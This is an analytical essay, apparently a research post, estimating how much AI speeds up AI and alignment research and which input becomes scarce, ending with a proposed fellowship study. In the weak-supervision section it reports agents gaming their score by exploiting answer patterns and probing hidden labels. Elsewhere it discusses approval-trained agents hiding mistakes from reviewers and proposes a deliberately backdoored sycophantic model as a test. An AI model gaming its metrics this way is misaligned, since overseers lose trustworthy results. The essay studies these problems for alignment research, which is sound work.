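| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers move time out of coding, so each hour of coding must have become much more productive for code output to rise eightfold. The extra code isn't worth much to them, but they have far more time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speedup can produce the same rise in output. The extra code is worth more in this case, but AI has reduced the time needed to write it by less.

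These effects cancel almost exactly only because of a coincidence. For elasticities near 1, Kwa derives the approximation

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where β is the share of time spent coding before AI and M is the rise in code output. The part in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, which means a rise of about 7.4 times. At 8 times it is only 0.08. If code output rose fortyfold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 11 at an elasticity of 2, so the method will get less precise if output keeps growing.

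The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The Cobb-Douglas result would be 1.87 if that share were 30% and 4.29 if it were 70%. Kwa is very uncertain about the share and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

The eightfold rise also can't have happened if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because other work already filled half their day and they could only double it even if coding took no time. Kwa thinks that the coding speedup is probably below 23 and that Anthropic's staff probably still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. If the elasticity between the sycophancy researcher's three stages were also at least 0.5, their total uplift would be at least 2.36.

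But Kwa's "everything else" includes ideation, analysis and meetings. The bound says nothing about whether better ideas can make up for careless analysis.

### Is the extra code worth as much?

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. It is below 2.83 partly because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and a model that allows for this gives 2.33 to 2.66. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's estimate, mostly because they are more worried that the new code is worth less than the old.

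AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval). If AI inflated Anthropic's line count by a middle value of 1.83 times, real output would have risen to 4.4 times the old level instead of 8, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Output was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times. The later models don't seem much wordier than the earlier ones, so most of the later rise probably had another cause. On the other hand, researchers who produce this much code may no longer have time to read and trim it.

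Some of the new code may also be barely useful, written only because AI made it quick to write. Suppose half of it is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. The eightfold rise then counts as a 4.4-fold rise, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless, because people choose to spend time on it that they could spend on other work. If AI makes it 25 times faster to write, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as code they would write by hand.

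That argument and the estimate as a whole work only if researchers spend their time sensibly, because the estimate treats how they divide their time as evidence of what their work is worth. Coding with an agent can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than the research needs. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better.

Each of these problems alone leaves the uplift near 2, but their effects multiply. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Real output would then have risen only about 2.5 times, which implies an uplift of roughly 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relied too much on a single metric.

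The total may also be higher. If AI makes researchers even 1.3 times as fast at everything except coding, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, staff put their own uplift at about 4, which may mean that AI was already helping with more than code.

Merged code is also only an early step in research. The code has to lead to completed experiments, and the experiments to conclusions that turn out to be right, and some of the gain can be lost at each step. Anthropic counts merged code, but nobody seems to have published a count of the conclusions it leads to.

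### Why the whole programme speeds up less

Even a correct figure for researchers would not tell us how fast an AI company's research is moving, because research also needs computing power. If AI makes everyone at a company three times as fast, they still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Kwa uses a rough model from Ryan Greenblatt:

programme speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

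If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes the programme 1.77 times as fast. To double the programme's speed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents used here are guesses. With them, the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll would make the programme 2.1 times as fast, which is at the top of the range Greenblatt has called plausible.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that researchers need a much larger uplift. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation at Anthropic. The argument has three steps:

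1. AI models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the uplift in researchers' work has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
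3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that it must be about 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. The agreement is weak support, since staff may overestimate their uplift and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The third step matters most for combining stage gains. Amdahl's law and the production functions above assume that a given amount of research always produces the same amount of progress, but if discoveries get harder to make, a constant uplift produces less and less progress.

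### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in pace?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this means making two years' worth of progress at the normal pace in one year, with AI's automation of research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

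In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview said that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling and that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement, which fits the stage-by-stage evidence. Kwa's estimate is compatible with this, because code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4 for researchers but, with Greenblatt's exponents, only 1.6 for the programme.

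Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, still put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to SiliconANGLE, the company was now less confident that it was still below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report had a central estimate just under 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

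Kwa's 2.83 becomes a programme speedup of 1.77, which is also compatible with the August statement. The version with some help beyond coding, where 3.22 becomes 1.90, is compatible as well. But Kwa's method has so many adjustable numbers that it would be hard for it to conflict with a figure slightly below 2. Cotra's first two steps turn the same 2.83 into a programme speedup of only about 1.3.

METR's own investigation used a different kind of evidence, the rate at which Anthropic's models improve on a combined index of benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that the models improved 1.9 times as fast in the year from October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If, as METR guesses, AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised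 the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so a company could double its score while improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

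On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had met it. Zinner points out that the second statement rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. The policy allows this because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain.

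Anthropic's April and August statements described progress it had already measured, while its November statement is partly a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing names no future model and gives no size or date for the acceleration.

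## Which input to alignment research becomes scarce

Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of its research. People who run or fund alignment research also have to decide what to spend more on, such as engineers, reviewers or chips. The scarce input is the one where a small amount of extra money would add most to progress.

Which input is scarce depends on what each one costs as well as how much it speeds up research. With the exponents Kwa takes from Greenblatt, 1% more labour speeds up a research programme by 0.55% and 1% more compute by 0.45%. Suppose a team spends $2 million a year on salaries and $1 million on chips. Spending an extra $10,000 on salaries speeds up its work by about 0.28%, and spending it on chips speeds up the work by 0.45%, so compute is the scarce input. At a company that spends ten times as much on chips as on salaries, labour is the scarce input by the same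 formula.

### Four hypotheses

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, notes for a team that does and funds alignment research, Africa (2026) says the field mostly lacks good problems and concepts. Africa expects AI to take over a task sooner if people can specify it clearly and check the output easily, so AI should be able to run a standard test on a new model before it can define deception precisely enough to be confident that a test measures it. In three of its five research agendas, the team said it hadn't found the right precise questions. Africa guesses that AI could make this conceptual work about twice as fast by suggesting definitions for a person to judge, and expects no larger change within 18 months.

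Africa also advised against funding people mainly for implementation, predicting that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). Those aren't alignment tasks, but the advice looks a little early.

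Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have too few researchers to pursue all their exciting directions for alignment research, which is evidence that implementation labour is the scarce input. Time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement. They want to hand the well-specified problems to agents, which would turn part of the labour shortage into a need for compute. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest use of coding agents at OpenAI costs $23,000 per researcher per day, which few small alignment groups could afford.

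Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the greatest danger is in checking the research. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model in situations where it could do serious harm, so they test substitutes, such as the model's honesty in invented scenarios, and then judge what the results mean. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Agents trained to win human approval would make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Later experiments expose errors in most fields, but an error in alignment research might come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

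They also worry about combining evidence from several tests. Suppose five tests would each wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will clear it in one case in 100,000. If the tests share an assumption that fails 5% of the time and makes them all useless, all five will clear it in at least one case in 20. Running more tests of the same kind would barely help, and agents that share training may produce many tests with the same flaw.

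Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is somewhat reassured that evaluation is a problem for other research too, because companies will work hard to solve it if it delays profitable kinds of automation. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can usually train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, so a solution that satisfies them may not be enough for alignment.

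The argument that compute will become the scarce input comes mainly from capabilities research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to consider a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. They expected that, even with 900 times the labour, a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold back progress.

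In August 2026, new security restrictions at OpenAI reduced the chips allocated to training experiments with its Astra-class models by a further 59% in a week. OpenAI said experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for them. Many alignment experiments use small models and need far less compute, but some failures may show up only when a model has worked as an agent for days.

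*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, places the main problem outside these four. It argues that automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of capable AI does. For example, a faster coding agent doesn't shorten a researcher's two-month wait for permission to study an unreleased model.

### Signs in the records

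Each hypothesis predicts something different about a team's work:

| Scarce input | Where time goes | What waits | Why projects end early | What the team would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and concepts | Choosing and defining questions | Agents and chips, because few projects are worth starting | The question proves vague or unimportant | An experienced research lead |
| Implementation labour | Code, data and runs | Planned experiments that nobody has built | Nobody has time to build them | An engineer or more agents |
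| Trustworthy checking | Rereading and rerunning | Finished results that nobody has checked | Nobody can tell what the result means | An independent reviewer or a better test |
| Compute | Waiting, or shrinking experiments to fit | Finished code that needs chips | The experiment costs too much | Chips |

These signs can mislead. If reviewers approve convincing mistakes quickly, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, unchecked results won't pile up, and poor checking will make the records look better. A long list of mediocre problems can also hide a shortage of good ones.

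When AI makes one stage much faster, the next doesn't necessarily become scarce. Suppose a reviewer has time to check six results a week and receives two. If AI doubles the number of results, the reviewer receives four and still has time to spare. Faster experiments can even make good ideas less scarce, if trying three training methods takes less time than working out in advance which is best.

A growing time share is just as ambiguous. Suppose analysis took 30% of a team's time before AI and takes 56% now. AI might have made everything except analysis three times as fast, while the team needed the same mix of work as before. Or AI might have made only analysis three times as fast, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, so the team chose to do much more of it. If an outside reviewer did an hour of checking by hand, the team would save an hour in the first case but only 20 minutes in the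 second. To tell the cases apart, we need the uplift at each stage and the elasticity as well as the time shares.

### Agents that studied weak supervision

Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one is the best-documented case of agents doing alignment research. The weak model stands in for people, who may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues used two small open models, with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The weak one labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot replies was better, and the strong one had to learn from those imperfect labels. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

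PGR = (strong model's score with weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23. With a PGR of 0.97, the strong model would score 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, and computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The two researchers' time would have cost about $16,800 at eight hours a day and $150 an hour, the rate that a follow-up project paid. The agents got much further for a similar sum, but they started with the researchers' code for the existing methods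 and were free to invent new ones.

This is strong evidence that implementation labour is becoming less scarce for problems with a reliable score. So is much of the labour of ideation, since the agents proposed and designed every experiment. People still influenced the agents' choices by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, which made progress much faster. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

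The project can't show whether good problems are scarce, because people chose the problem. Anthropic picked one that was unusually easy to automate, with a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. The hypothesis about problems and concepts concerns work like choosing this problem and building a fair test for it.

The evidence on checking is mixed. The agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Others changed a single prediction and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Yet they say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods takes them far less time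 than coming up with the methods would. Where the score is hard to cheat, checking may take little of people's time, with most of the effort going into building the score. Wen and colleagues expect that to be the next bottleneck.

A high score also didn't guarantee a useful method. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, but the runner-up worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which could be noise. They suspect their own simple setup was at fault. The failure is compatible with two of the hypotheses. The score may have measured the wrong thing, or the researchers may have needed many more large training runs to get the method working. The main project used models so small that each training run took less than two hours, so it couldn't test whether compute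 is scarce.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied newer agents to ten known failures, including sycophancy. They also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

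The more informative experiment compared 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Within a problem that already has good tests, a person's idea for a method no longer seems to help much. Agents in both groups had read the same research literature, so the experiment doesn't show that human ideas are useless. It also doesn't cover the choice of problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had put a lot of work into the tests themselves, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark they considered. Methods tuned on only one benchmark failed to generalise.

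Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is some progress on the question of scale and a better sign for practical use than the April attempt, though the score still covers only failures that people already know how to measure.

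### More ideas than a team can pursue

Anthropic's staff have more ideas than they can pursue, which suggests that labour or compute is scarce. Anthropic also says that people's remaining advantage is judgement, including about which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. This suggests that good problems are scarce, and both shortages could exist at once.

Suppose a team has forty proposals, can carry out ten, and can't tell which are worthwhile. If only five are, a random ten will include 1.25 of them on average. Doubling the team's capacity would raise that to 2.5, and perfect judgement would raise it to five. If thirty of the forty are worthwhile, doubling capacity would raise the average from 7.5 to 15, while perfect judgement would raise it only to ten. The team starts with thirty proposals left over in both cases, so the number left over doesn't indicate which input is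 scarce. The team could carry out a few of the leftover proposals at random to estimate how many are worthwhile.

Anthropic suggests that volume might make up for weaker judgement, since agents can try many ideas with little effort. It did in the April project, because a bad idea only got a low score. But if a person has to decide what each attempt showed, a hundred mediocre attempts require a great deal of the judgement they were supposed to replace. In the next-step test, Claude often improved on researchers' detours but rarely on their good decisions, which suggests that models can't yet make all of these judgements themselves.

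For alignment, I'd therefore give most weight to two hypotheses: that good problems become scarce, and that checking does. These overlap more than the table implies. A good test turns a vague concern into a precise question and makes the answer checkable, so a shortage of people who can design such tests would look like a shortage of either. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups test design with conceptual research. Designing the test is often the hardest part of an experimental project, and AI could automate the other parts without automating that one.

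### What carries over from company research

Nobody seems to have published data on how much time an alignment team, fellowship or institute spends on each stage of research, or how many items are queued at each stage. OpenAI counts workweeks spent on alignment but doesn't divide them by stage. In the two Anthropic projects, people did little of the work that a time study would record. The remark about three agendas out of five is one team's description of itself.

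Results from AI companies' general research probably carry over well to implementation in experimental alignment work. Repairing a crashed training run is much the same job whether the aim is to make the model more capable or less sycophantic. Cotton-Barratt expects the skills needed for the two kinds of research to overlap so much that nobody needs to make a special effort to automate alignment experiments.

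The results apply less well to total uplift. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering. The forecast is based on about a week of work and a model that its author calls highly uncertain. A comment that the post endorses distinguishes fields that benefit from many mediocre attempts, or at least aren't harmed by them, from fields that advance only through brilliant ideas. A company's figure for total uplift averages over a mix of work that may contain much more of the first kind.

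We can learn very little about conceptual work from the company results. AI can help to prove a clearly stated theorem, and a proof is easy to check compared with most research, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem captures the danger that prompted it. Cotton-Barratt notes that this kind of research has no verifiable signal of progress, so we lack a good way to train AI for it or to measure the uplift. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that automating it well would come close to solving alignment, because the same AI could then work out how to automate the rest. Uplift may therefore matter most in conceptual work, where we have the least evidence about it.

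Researchers may shift towards conceptual work as agents take over tasks with a clear numerical goal. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) hopes that automating such tasks will free researchers to study how AI could cause harm, design new measures and interpret surprising results. Conceptual work would then take a growing share of alignment researchers' time. That could mean it is scarce, or only that they now have time for it.

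### A feasible study

A research fellowship would be a good place to measure how much AI contributes at each stage of research, because its fellows start together and work on projects of similar length. Suppose forty fellows each do four two-week experimental projects in random order. Each fellow does one project with AI allowed throughout and three with AI forbidden at a different stage each time (ideation, implementation or analysis). Researchers would then compare each restricted project with the unrestricted one.

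That wouldn't reveal the scarce input, because AI could help greatly with something the fellows already have plenty of. A second random draw could therefore give each project one of four supplements worth $5,000: an experienced research lead, an engineer, an independent checker, or chips. At $150 an hour, $5,000 would buy about 33 hours of a person's time. Before the draw, the fellows would say how much they would pay for each supplement. They might misjudge what would help, particularly if they don't know how many mistakes they are missing.

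An app would prompt each fellow at five random times a day to record which stage they were working on and whether they were waiting for anything. The possible answers should include "waiting for permission", to test the claim about institutions. Eight weeks would give 200 answers per person, enough to estimate a time share of 30% to within about six percentage points. Every Friday, the fellows would count the untried ideas they consider worth trying, the experiments waiting for chips, the finished runs nobody has interpreted and the conclusions nobody outside the project has checked. They would also record how many items entered and left each queue, and why they dropped any project.

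Three experts would then grade each finished project for soundness and importance without knowing its conditions, and one of them would rerun the main result. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 10, forty projects in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about one point, but probably not a smaller one. At three hours per grader per project, grading would cost about $216,000. With the supplements, the study would cost about $1 million on top of the fellows' pay.

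Expert graders can miss the same errors as the people they grade, so some projects should have a known answer. For example, the organisers could secretly train a model to be sycophantic only towards users who claim to be doctors, then ask the fellows whether the model is safe to use. If projects with an independent checker reached the right answer more often, that would be direct evidence that checking is scarce, even if the graders had noticed no difference.

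Conceptual teams need a different version, because two weeks is rarely long enough to develop a new concept. They could keep the same diaries but count open questions and unreviewed arguments instead of experiments. For the randomised part, researchers could turn vague concerns into precise definitions, using AI for some concerns and not for others. Other researchers, who aren't told which definitions were written with AI, would then spend a few days looking for counterexamples to each one. Comparing how long people take to produce a definition that survives, with and without AI, would test Africa's guess of a twofold speedup. In a second round a year later, graders could check whether anyone had found the definitions useful, which the search for counterexamples can't establish.
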